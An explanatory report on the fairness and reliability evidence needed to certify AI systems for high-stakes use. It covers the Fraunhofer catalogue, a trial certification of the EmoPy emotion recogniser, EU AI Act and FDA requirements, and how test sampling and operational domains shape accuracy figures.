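# Fairness and reliability evidence required before certifying AI systems for high-stakes use

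## What certification is, shown on one system

Certification is a formal statement that something meets stated requirements. For an AI system, the developer (the organisation that builds the system and is responsible for its approval) or an outside body makes this statement about one system and one use. Certification matters most where errors do serious harm, such as when a hospital uses a program to find tumours or a bank uses one to refuse loans. The patient and the loan applicant cannot test the program, and often the hospital and the bank cannot either, so they all depend on someone having examined the evidence beforehand.

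An inspector can read the code of conventional software and see which rule leads to which output. A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples, and even its makers often cannot explain a particular answer. Most of the evidence for such a system therefore comes from running it on many cases with known answers and recording how often it goes wrong, for whom, and in what circumstances.

Developers can do this counting and issue the statement themselves, which is called self-certification, or an outside body can do both. DEKRA, a German testing company, says in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* that it is now authorised to carry out conformity assessments of emotion recognition systems. In a conformity assessment, a developer shows that a high-risk system meets the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, before anyone sells or uses it.

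A certificate can also cover an organisation rather than its products. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company handles its AI work. An auditor applying it might ask who is responsible for risks, or what staff do after a complaint. Certifying a product requires measuring the program itself, and this standard sets no limit on a program's errors. A company could therefore answer all the auditor's questions well and still sell a program that misreads half of the elderly faces it processes.

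Most of the measurements discussed here concern reliability or fairness. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) describe both in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published for developers and auditors. Reliability is the quality of a system's answers across its application domain, meaning the full range of people, inputs and conditions it will encounter in the use its developer intends. Robustness, a part of reliability, is the degree to which the answers stay correct when the input gets worse or changes slightly, for example because of a noisy sensor or a face half in shadow. In the catalogue, robustness applies only up to a limit. Past a certain level of darkness, for example, nobody expects a correct answer, and the developer should have a check that intercepts the image before the system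 classifies it.

The catalogue defines fairness as the absence of unjustified disadvantage. A recruitment program is unfair if it rejects women it would have invited to interview if they had been men. A system that doesn't distribute anything desirable can also be unfair by working worse for some people than for others, as when voice control fails on certain accents.

To find such differences, an assessor has to split the results by subgroup, because the overall figure can hide them. A subgroup is a part of the affected population that shares a personal trait, a condition of use or a combination of these, and whose results the assessor reports separately. If a subgroup supplies 2% of the test cases and the system is 23 percentage points less accurate on it than on everybody else, overall accuracy drops by less than half a point, which is too little to notice.

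### How the Fraunhofer catalogue works

The catalogue runs to about 160 pages and sorts the risks of an AI system into six dimensions: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and autonomy, which covers the division of control between people and the system. The developer first writes a short profile of the system, describing its task, its inputs and outputs, the setting it will work in and the settings where nobody should use it. The developer also separates the AI application from any larger machine that contains it. In a self-driving car, the application includes the pedestrian detector and the software that checks its outputs for consistency, but not the route planner.

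The next step is to rate, for each dimension, the damage a failure could do. On fairness, a system that decides about visas, school places or credit is rated high, while one that transcribes speech is rated medium. On reliability, a system is rated high if a wrong answer can injure someone or cause a major financial loss. A dimension rated low is not examined further, but reliability cannot be rated low. Poretschkin and colleagues reason that if wrong answers did no damage, a generator of random outputs could do the job equally well, and there would be nothing worth assessing.

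Each dimension rated medium or high then goes through a risk analysis. For fairness, the developer lists the groups the system might disadvantage, starting from the traits in German equal-treatment law (ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability, age and sexual identity) and adding any others the setting suggests. The developer must also say which differences in treatment would be justified. An insurer, for example, may be justified in charging by age but not by gender. For reliability, the developer describes the application domain and decides how much residual risk, the risk left after all protective measures, is acceptable for the use.

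The developer has to turn the aims from the risk analysis into criteria that someone else can check. Wherever possible, each criterion consists of a metric and a target interval, the range in which the measured value must fall. If the interval has a lower limit, that limit is a minimum performance requirement, a threshold set in advance from the risk analysis that the system has to exceed. The catalogue sets no such thresholds itself, because a number suited to one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of the BLEU score, which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its closeness to a human one. They cite a recommended minimum of 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. For fairness, they list nineteen possible definitions, some of which can conflict. The developer has to choose from these, set the target interval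 and justify both choices in writing.

The measures come only after that, and they include everything the developer did to lower the risks or test for them. The catalogue groups them by whether they apply to the data, the model, the surrounding software, or the system in operation. Some require documents, some require test reports on data not used in training, and some require a description of a process, such as how outputs are monitored after launch. An assessor may accept the developer's tests or, for greater assurance, run new ones.

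To reach an overall judgement, the developer compares the results with the criteria and records every shortfall. The developer then rates the risk remaining from the shortfalls in each dimension as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The verdict cannot be positive if any risk is unacceptable, and must be positive if all are negligible. In all other cases, the developer has to argue that the non-negligible risks are unavoidable because reducing them would make another dimension worse. For example, a bank might accept a slightly less accurate credit model because experts can interpret it.

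So much depends on the intervals, especially on when the developer sets them, because a developer who already has the results can choose intervals that contain them.

### An installation that reads faces

RIOT is a film by the artist Karen Palmer that changes with the viewer's facial expression. The viewer stands in front of a screen and meets looters and police in the middle of a riot, while a webcam records. A program called EmoPy classifies the expression. Thoughtworks, the software company that hosted Palmer as artist in residence and built EmoPy alongside the film, says the story branches depending on whether the viewer's dominant emotion appears to be fear, anger or calm. The installation was shown in New York in 2018.

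Three researchers in Graz, Austria, chose this system for a trial certification, described in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025). They chose it because the code is open and fairly small, the documentation looked thorough, and the program is part of a real installation with a real use. They assessed only the part that takes a centred image of a face and returns an emotion. The makers had not disclosed which trained model the installation ran, so the researchers assessed a reconstruction. They assumed the model was EmoPy's standard convolutional network, a type of model that scans an image for small patterns, and that it distinguished anger, fear, calm and surprise, one emotion more than Thoughtworks mentions.

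The researchers rated both fairness and reliability as medium. The program processes faces but hardly affects anyone's rights, and a wrong reading spoils the experience but does little harm. They also rated autonomy and data protection as medium, but left these out to keep the work manageable. A complete verdict under the catalogue would need to cover all four.

The 2025 attempt to certify EmoPy ended in a refusal. Autischer and colleagues judged that the system performed well enough for its purpose and could pass on reliability once someone supplied robustness tests and the missing documentation. It was far from passing on fairness because nobody had defined which groups to compare or which metric to use, or properly checked for bias. Normally the developers would use these findings to fix the system and try again, but EmoPy's developers had long since moved on to other work.

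The researchers then took on the developers' role and reported the results in January 2026. They first rebuilt the original model, training it on two public collections of facial expressions, FER-2013 and the Extended Cohn-Kanade dataset. It classified 53.88% of the validation images correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions. It did better on the Cohn-Kanade images (60.80%) than on the FER-2013 ones (51.29%). Neither collection had labels for sex, race or age, so the researchers could not compare accuracy between groups. For a rough picture of who was in the data, they used FairFace, a software library that estimates these traits from photographs. By its estimates, the data had far more white faces than others, and ages were concentrated in the middle bands.

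Running EmoPy also exposed a fault that readers could not have found from its published accuracy figures and tables of which emotions it mixed up. The model's average confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, was about 27% even when the answer was right. A model with no preference among the four possible answers would assign 25% to each.

The rebuilt system has a deeper network with more than 300,000 adjustable parameters. The researchers added a third collection of faces, RAF-DB, which brought the total to 23,630 original images. They also replaced the 28 generic alterations used in the original training with a smaller set that imitates conditions the webcam might capture: dim light, strong contrast, noise, blur, a tilted head, strands of hair, caps and headscarves. The altered copies increased the dataset to 259,930 images, or eleven for each original. The researchers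 discarded half of the over-represented calm faces and gave the rarer emotions more weight in training. Every image now had labels for sex (male, female or unsure), race (Caucasian, African-American or Asian) and age, in five bands from infancy to 70 and over. The researchers looked for more training images for the oldest band but found none.

### What the rebuilt system achieved

The researchers set 60% as the minimum accuracy, and the new model reached 68.19% on its test images.

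| Group or condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All test images | 68.19% |
| Women | 69.78% |
| Men | 66.22% |
| Caucasian | nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| Aged 0 to 69 | above 68% |
| Aged 70 and over | 45.61% |
| Blurred images | 54.89% |
| All other alterations | above 66% |

The new model's gain of about fourteen points over the old one is probably real, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the new evaluation data include RAF-DB images and the old data did not. The new model scored 78.75% on its training images, so some of what it learned does not carry over to new faces. Average confidence rose from 27% to 78.7%, which is an improvement only if the model's predictions are correct about that often.

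The gap between women and men is 3.56 points, and the gap between the best and worst results by race is 7.85. The researchers called both acceptable, but in reporting the results they did not say how large a gap would have been unacceptable. Under the catalogue, developers fix and justify an acceptable interval before they test. The 60% minimum does not set a limit on the gaps, since it applied to the test set as a whole. Had it applied to each subgroup and condition, the over-70s and the blurred images would both have missed it, and African-American faces would have cleared it by about two points.

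The result for people over 70 is the weakest, more than 22 points below that for everyone younger. Facial expression models are known to work less well on older faces, and Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) write that these models often show demographic biases, particularly by age. The researchers in Graz accepted the figure because they could find no further training data and because elderly people were not the main audience for the installation. They added that for other deployments the gap would have to be resolved before certification. The lack of data explains the gap but has no bearing on whether it is tolerable. Only the point about the audience does, and people over 70 can still visit an art exhibition and step in front of the camera.

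The written results give a percentage for each group but not the number of faces behind it. The oldest band must contain at least 57 faces, because that is the smallest group that can produce its score of 45.61% (26 correct). Larger groups could produce the same score, but if the true number is near 57, the score is only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy for that band.

The case for accepting the result on blurred images is better. The new model's accuracy on them was 54.89%, about the same as the old model's on ordinary images, but the researchers argued that whoever runs the installation can control blur. That is plausible for a fixed webcam with a viewer at a known distance, and an operator can check on the spot by looking at the pictures. Accuracy stayed above 66% for all the other alterations, including simulated headscarves and caps.

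From this evidence, the researchers concluded that the system meets the catalogue's requirements for fairness and reliability, with gaps between groups within acceptable bounds in every category tested. Age was one of those categories, and the 45.61% figure seems hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The researchers acknowledged that they had certified their own system and that a pass under the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

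A wrong turn in a film harms nobody, so the researchers could settle most of these points by their own judgement. Where a misread face has consequences, they would have to defend each of those judgements. They compared people by sex, race and age, one trait at a time, which doesn't show whether results differed between older women and older men, or between people with facial paralysis and everyone else. A developer would need a way to decide which groups to compare, and how many people over 70 to test before anyone could rely on the result. The researchers compared the groups by accuracy, which counts a calm face read as angry the same as an angry face read as calm. They produced blur and darkness by altering stored photographs, and it is an open question which conditions a developer should test for a camera in, say, a hospital corridor, and how severe to make them. The people who built the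 system also decided that 45.61% was good enough, which leaves open who else should have had a say.

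## What laws and standards require before approval

The Fraunhofer catalogue is voluntary, so a developer whose system fails it can usually sell the system anyway. The EU's AI Act requires this kind of evidence for many uses that can do serious harm, but these duties have not yet taken effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many medical devices may be sold, has drafted detailed recommendations for devices that use AI. The Act and the FDA draft describe the kinds of evidence a developer should produce, but they contain very few numbers.

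The AI Act's requirements apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Many of these are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recognising emotions, grading students, choosing job applicants, deciding on credit or public benefits, and examining asylum claims. A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside body's approval under certain EU product laws. This second rule covers many medical devices.

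### The evidence behind an AI Act approval

Article 9 requires a risk management system, which means finding risks, reducing them and checking again for as long as the AI system is in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the developer has to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article covers only risks that better design or better information for the deployer could reasonably reduce.

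The developer must first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for risks that design cannot eliminate, and then give the deployer information and training. For the faces of people over 70 that the rebuilt EmoPy misread, the developer would first look for more training images. If there were none, a control might detect older faces and withhold the answer. The developer could not rely on a warning in the manual without first trying both of these measures.

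Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that the risk remaining after mitigation "is judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It does not specify who makes that judgement or how much risk is too much. Developers who assess their own systems make the judgement themselves.

Article 9 is stricter about timing and requires developers to test the system before they sell it or put it into service, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. For example, a threshold might require a program to miss no more than 5% of tumours. Setting thresholds in advance stops developers from fitting them to the results, but not from choosing lenient ones. A developer who set a minimum accuracy of 60% in advance would have followed the rule on timing, but would still need to explain why 60% is enough.

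The developer must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Few other parts of the Act single out a group by age.

The European Commission's *Article 10* page states that the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the deployer will use the system and, to the extent that the intended purpose requires, reflect the place and setting of use. A dataset with hardly any faces over 70 might be adequate for a system used in a nightclub, but it would be hard to defend for one used in a care home. A developer who moves a system from one to the other therefore needs to reassess the data, even if the program stays the same.

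The same article requires developers to examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 4a allows them to use sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. Developers must also identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them. The developers of a high-risk system would therefore have to record and address a problem like the researchers' failure to find older faces.

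Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers data, but representative data do not guarantee equal results. A system can be less accurate for a group that is well represented in its training data, for example because the group's faces are harder to read in poor light. The Act names no fairness metric and sets no maximum difference between groups, so a developer who meets the representativeness requirement must still decide, largely without guidance in the text, whether a gap of, say, eight percentage points is tolerable.

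Developers must give some of the results to deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy that the developer tested and the deployer can expect, along with the metrics and any known circumstances that could affect it. If the rebuilt EmoPy had been a high-risk product, its instructions would have needed to mention blur. Instructions must also give the system's performance for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used, but only "when appropriate", a phrase the Act does not define. A developer who leaves out the figure for over-70s would have to argue that the omission was appropriate, which is difficult if older people are among the intended users.

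The requirements are stricter for the file that the developer keeps for the authorities. Annex IV of the Act lists the file's contents, which include the system's accuracy for specific people or groups, the metrics for potentially discriminatory effects, and signed and dated test reports. The dates help an inspector check whether the thresholds were set before the results came in. Under the July 2026 amendments, smaller companies may present this file in a simplified form.

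Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, a system should withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the developer must declare its accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. The article sets no numerical thresholds and instead directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page shows. Developers therefore have to decide how much darkness or noise to include in tests, and how far performance may fall before a system is no longer robust enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions.

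### When an outside body has to look

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, developers carry out their own conformity assessments for most stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, credit, education and public benefits. In this procedure, called internal control, the developer checks its quality management and technical file against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system complies. No outside body needs to see the test results before the system goes on sale, although authorities can demand the file later.

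Biometric systems are the exception. They include emotion recognition systems, so a commercial system similar to EmoPy could be covered. The developer of a biometric system may choose internal control only after applying harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, to the relevant requirements. If these do not exist, or the developer has applied them only in part, the assessment must be done by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess systems under the Act. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

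The notified body examines the developer's quality management and technical file. It can access the training and test data and demand further evidence when necessary. If it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. For a system like EmoPy, that could mean testing on more faces of people over 70.

AI in products is assessed under the product's own law. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, keeps medical devices in this group. The body that assesses a device under medical device law also checks whether its AI meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. Bodies that already assess products can do this if earlier checks confirmed qualities including independence and technical competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

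Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The manufacturer of a high-risk AI product keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. If the product law does not require assessment by an outside body, the use of AI does not by itself create that requirement.

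The amendments also narrow the Act's reach over some products. Machinery has moved to a list of products to which Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly. For the remaining products, which include medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited. Makers of medical AI cannot yet be sure which duties will apply in full.

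Special rules apply to companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot. If the system needs an outside assessment and is not part of a regulated product, the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, is generally responsible for the assessment. The Commission has notified bodies carry it out on its behalf, and the developer pays.

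A substantial modification to an approved system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the developer described the change in advance and the first assessment covered it.

### The dates after the July 2026 amendments

The original timetable would have brought in the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and postponed them:

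| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards were late, as were the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. These delays made compliance more burdensome than the legislators had expected.

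If a developer puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk requirements apply only once its design changes significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain in use for years without the evidence that an identical program released a month later would need. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they haven't changed. An employer or bank buying a system around these dates has good reason to ask for the evidence anyway.

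### What European standards add

The EU AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, accuracy, robustness, human oversight, quality management and conformity assessment. The two organisations are drafting them in a joint committee with experts from industry, research and civil society.

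If a developer follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. This presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The citation comes with an annex that matches clauses of the standard to requirements of the Act, so developers can see which duties the presumption covers. Following standards is voluntary, but a developer who doesn't follow them has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption.

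The draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, in October 2025. The Commission requested it because the goals and definitions of the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management that the Act requires. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

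EN 18286 covers the developer's organisation, such as who is responsible for testing and how the company keeps records. Evidence about the system itself depends more on the other standards in the programme, including prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias, and the multi-part prEN 18229 on accuracy, robustness, logging, transparency and human oversight.

In May 2026 the Commission still expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first harmonised standards that year, after which it would review them. Publication alone therefore does not give a standard legal effect, and a developer who buys a newly published standard should check the Official Journal before relying on it. The delay affects makers of biometric systems most, because they cannot choose internal control without cited standards or common specifications.

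The standards seem unlikely to supply the missing thresholds because, like the Fraunhofer catalogue, they have to work for very different uses, from exam grading to border control. They can standardise how developers choose a metric, count errors and document the choice, which would at least make different developers' results easier to compare.

### The FDA's draft for medical devices

Under American medical device law, the FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence and decides whether a device that needs its authorisation can go on sale. The standard of proof depends on the type of application. In the common 510(k) procedure, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, which can be a device without AI. Under premarket approval, which is generally for the riskiest devices, the evidence must give reasonable assurance that the device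 is safe and effective.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes what manufacturers should submit. Its recommendations are not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. But the recommendations are much more specific than the AI Act, partly because they concern one sector with a long history of clinical trials.

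Manufacturers should show that their data match the intended patients in age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease severity and other relevant traits, and that the data also match the intended equipment and places of care. The FDA considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A large teaching hospital and a small community hospital, for instance, can differ in their patients, their scanners and the skill of their staff.

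The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and the manufacturer should keep the test data away from the model's developers. For example, if doctors tend to place a ruler beside suspicious moles before photographing them, a melanoma detector can learn to recognise rulers. It would still score well on test photographs from the same clinics, because those would also contain rulers. Photographs from a clinic with other habits could expose the mistake.

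Manufacturers who submit data from abroad need to explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. The FDA may expect a higher proportion of American data for an AI device than for a conventional one, since a model can pick up local patterns that its users cannot see. These expectations are similar to the AI Act's rule on the geographical setting, but are clearer about what data to collect.

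**Subgroup analysis.** The FDA says manufacturers should generally break results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, including the brand of camera, and where relevant by conditions of use such as the user's skill. If demographic information is missing, they should explain why and how they have controlled the resulting risk.

The number of patients required in each subgroup depends on what the manufacturer claims about the device. If the manufacturer makes a specific performance claim about a subgroup, the study needs enough patients from that subgroup to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, a "reasonable" number is enough, provided the results are still meaningful. A manufacturer can therefore avoid a larger study by making no separate claim about patients over 70, for example, even though those patients will still use the device.

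Poor results can still affect the approval. If they show that the device is unsafe for a subgroup, the manufacturer may have to narrow its intended population. The draft sets no numerical threshold for this.

Manufacturers should fix their criteria for success in advance, as under the AI Act, and justify them clinically, for instance with earlier studies. They should justify the sample size and plan how to account for testing many outcomes, which makes a chance success more likely. In the submission, they should state which model version they tested and how it differs, if at all, from the version on sale. Otherwise a manufacturer could adjust the model after seeing the test data and present the old study as evidence for the adjusted model.

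The FDA is also unusually careful about how the correct answers used to test a device are determined. If they come from doctors' opinions, the manufacturer should describe the doctors' qualifications, how they settled disagreements and how much their answers varied. An accuracy of 90% means less if two experienced doctors often disagree about the same scan.

A repeatability study checks whether a device gives the same result when someone repeats a measurement under the same conditions. A reproducibility study changes a condition, such as the operator or the machine. The FDA asks for such an evaluation when feasible and appropriate. It also asks for robustness tests against foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use, in proportion to the risk.

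For many devices, testing the model alone is not enough. When a program helps radiologists read scans, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, which compares how well radiologists perform with and without the program. An accurate program can still do harm if doctors trust it when it is wrong, and a test without doctors would miss this.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had placed the final version on its lower-priority B-list for fiscal year 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it was among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. That fiscal year ends in September 2027, so the final version could come well into that year. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and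 asked for comments on topics including how to evaluate them before sale.

The FDA works with other countries' regulators in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Several of the ten principles in the forum's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) match the FDA draft: independent training and test data, data that represent the intended patients, and attention to how people and the device perform together. The document sets no numerical thresholds either.

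### How the requirements compare

The two regimes differ most in who examines the evidence and how precisely they define the groups. They leave developers in much the same position on how large a gap is acceptable.

| Question | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Recommendations only |
| Minimum performance | Developer sets it before testing | Manufacturer sets it before testing, with a clinical justification |
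| Groups to report | Specific groups of intended users, in the instructions "when appropriate" | Sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site, equipment and others |
| Largest acceptable gap | No figure | No figure |
| Test data | Representative of the people and setting | Also from separate sites, possibly three or more in the US |
| Cases per group | No figure | Enough to support any specific claim, otherwise a "reasonable" number |
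| Who assesses | Developer for most stand-alone systems, an outside body for many biometric systems and products | FDA |

American rules for automated decisions about people, such as in hiring or lending, are more scattered. No general federal law requires developers to prove that such a system is fair or reliable before it is used. Federal anti-discrimination laws apply, but they are usually enforced after someone complains. California employment regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025 don't require employers to test for bias, but they make such testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy regulations also require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. New York City allows employers to use certain hiring tools only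 after an independent bias audit.

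## Defining the conditions of use and the groups to test

The laws and guidance leave developers to set their own thresholds, but a threshold means little until the developer states where and for which groups the system must meet it. The rebuilt EmoPy classified 68% of its test images correctly, but only 45.61% of the faces of people over 70. The same program would be right about half the time in a care home where four out of five faces belonged to people over 70. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), an analysis of the AI Act's accuracy requirement, makes the more general point that test scores do not indicate how a system will perform in use if the test data do not match the data it will process there.

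A developer therefore has to define the application domain before measuring anything, including how often each kind of case occurs in it.

### A definition in three parts

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, audits machine-learning systems. Its auditors ask for a domain definition in three parts. The white paper's example is a system that looks for scratches in painted metal parts made by one type of machine at several sites in Austria.

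The first part describes how the data arise in practice and the setting in which the system will work. For the scratch detector, that means the machine, what it produces and where it stands. The second part gives the technical limits on the inputs, such as the sizes and colours of the metal parts and the resolution of the photographs. An engineer at another company with the same machine could use this information to work out whether the detector is meant for that company's production line.

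The engineer would still not know how well the detector would do there. The third part addresses this by describing how someone with access to the whole domain would draw independent test cases from it. This sampling procedure fixes the reference distribution, which is how often each kind of case turns up in the test. Anyone who knows the procedure can interpret the reported accuracy and repeat the measurement.

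Nobody can list every possible case and its probability, so the conditions of use have to be defined by a procedure for collecting cases. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, suggest describing in words how someone could collect one random case at a time. For a program that sorts emergency patients by urgency, the description might be "every adult who arrives at one of these twelve hospitals during a week chosen at random". People who know the field but did not build the system should all understand the description the same way.

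In practice, people will understand the written description of a system's domain slightly differently. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore borrow the "average informed user" from legal practice and define the true domain as what reasonably informed users, taken together, would understand the text to mean. This makes it harder for a developer to argue after a failure that the case was outside the domain, though two auditors could still disagree about a borderline case.

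The company's auditors have seen several faulty definitions. One typical mistake is training and testing a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, then offering it throughout Europe. Another is not specifying how the data were recorded. Some developers also imitate operating conditions with image filters, as the researchers in Graz did for blur and darkness, instead of collecting real examples.

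Systems that judge people need the same precision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's data requirements into questions for developers of hiring software, such as whether the test data reflect the country, language and educational qualifications where the software will be used, and whether the applicants and jobs are realistic. Tests on applications for software jobs in Ireland would provide little evidence about nurses applying in Portugal.

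### How vehicle makers draw the boundary

Makers of automated vehicles have a similar tool, the operational design domain, which states the conditions under which a system is designed to work, for example on motorways, in daylight and below a certain speed. The international standard ISO 34503 sorts these conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other road users, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026).

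The idea is now part of international regulation. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June, according to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley reports in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic.

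An operational design domain mainly sets the range of conditions a system is designed for, while TÜV AUSTRIA's definition also specifies how often each condition occurs within that range. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, give the example of airports in Toulouse and Montreal, whose weather follows different distributions. A runway detector approved for the same range of weather at both airports could still fail more often in Montreal if it performs poorly in snow.

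Cappi and colleagues were designing a dataset for such a detector, which helps an aircraft land by finding the runway in a camera image. To simplify the task, they limited the domain to images with a single relevant runway, fully visible and with standard striped markings. They noted that the engineers responsible for the whole landing system would have to agree to these limits, because some airports have parallel runways. A narrower domain is easier to test, but someone then has to prevent the system from being used outside it. A vehicle can sometimes detect that it has left its domain and hand over control. A hiring program would need a similar check to detect kinds of applications it was never tested on.

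The definition should also specify how to treat conditions it doesn't mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains the two modes in OpenODD, a format for describing these domains. Restrictive mode excludes everything unmentioned, while permissive mode includes it. Restrictive mode seems better for certification, since under permissive mode a developer would be claiming good performance in conditions nobody had thought of.

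Experts who write these definitions tend to overlook how conditions depend on each other. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out that the range of a single condition is often obvious, but links such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility are hard to specify in advance. They propose deriving the definition from recorded data instead. This captures links the experts overlooked but omits any condition that nobody recorded.

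### How sampling changes the score

In TÜV AUSTRIA's example, 80% of the painted parts are blue and 20% are red. Simple random sampling gives every part the same chance of entering the test, so about 80% of the test parts will be blue. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the parts by colour and then draws a chosen number from each group, in this case equal numbers.

Suppose the detector judges 85% of blue parts correctly but only 5% of red ones. The overall accuracy is then:

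- with simple random sampling, 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 5% = 69%
- with equal numbers of each colour, 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 5% = 45%

Both figures are correct. The first estimates the share of the factory's output that the detector will judge correctly, and the second is the average of its results on the two colours. Schweighofer and colleagues also work through two other cases:

| Accuracy on blue | Accuracy on red | Overall, simple random sample | Overall, equal numbers |
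|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 69% | 45% |
| 20% | 85% | 33% | 52.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The sampling method makes no difference when the detector works equally well on both colours. Otherwise, the overall score can easily mislead a buyer who sees no other figure. If 80% of parts are blue, a detector tested on a simple random sample could score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the test used equal numbers of red and blue parts, the detector would have to judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly to reach the same score.

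A developer can obtain both figures by using stratified sampling to test enough red parts, then weighting each colour's accuracy by its share in actual use to recover the 69%. Nessler and colleagues accept heavier sampling of critical cases if the developer adjusts the performance measures and justifies the adjustment mathematically. The developer should therefore report each group's accuracy, its share of the test data and its share in actual use.

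The AI Act's phrase "sufficiently representative" does not settle these questions. In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Nessler and colleagues argued that the phrase is meaningless for test data unless the data are drawn at random from a well-defined distribution after the model is trained. They also objected to fixed test sets for certification, because knowledge of the test cases would eventually influence training. Two years later, Schweighofer and colleagues still found no exact definition of representativeness for the large, complex datasets used in machine learning.

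*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) typically uses "representative" in a second sense, to mean that a dataset can support an accurate model for the target population. Training data can be representative in this sense even if the developer has deliberately added extra examples of a rare group. In test data, the same additions would change the overall score unless the developer corrected for them.

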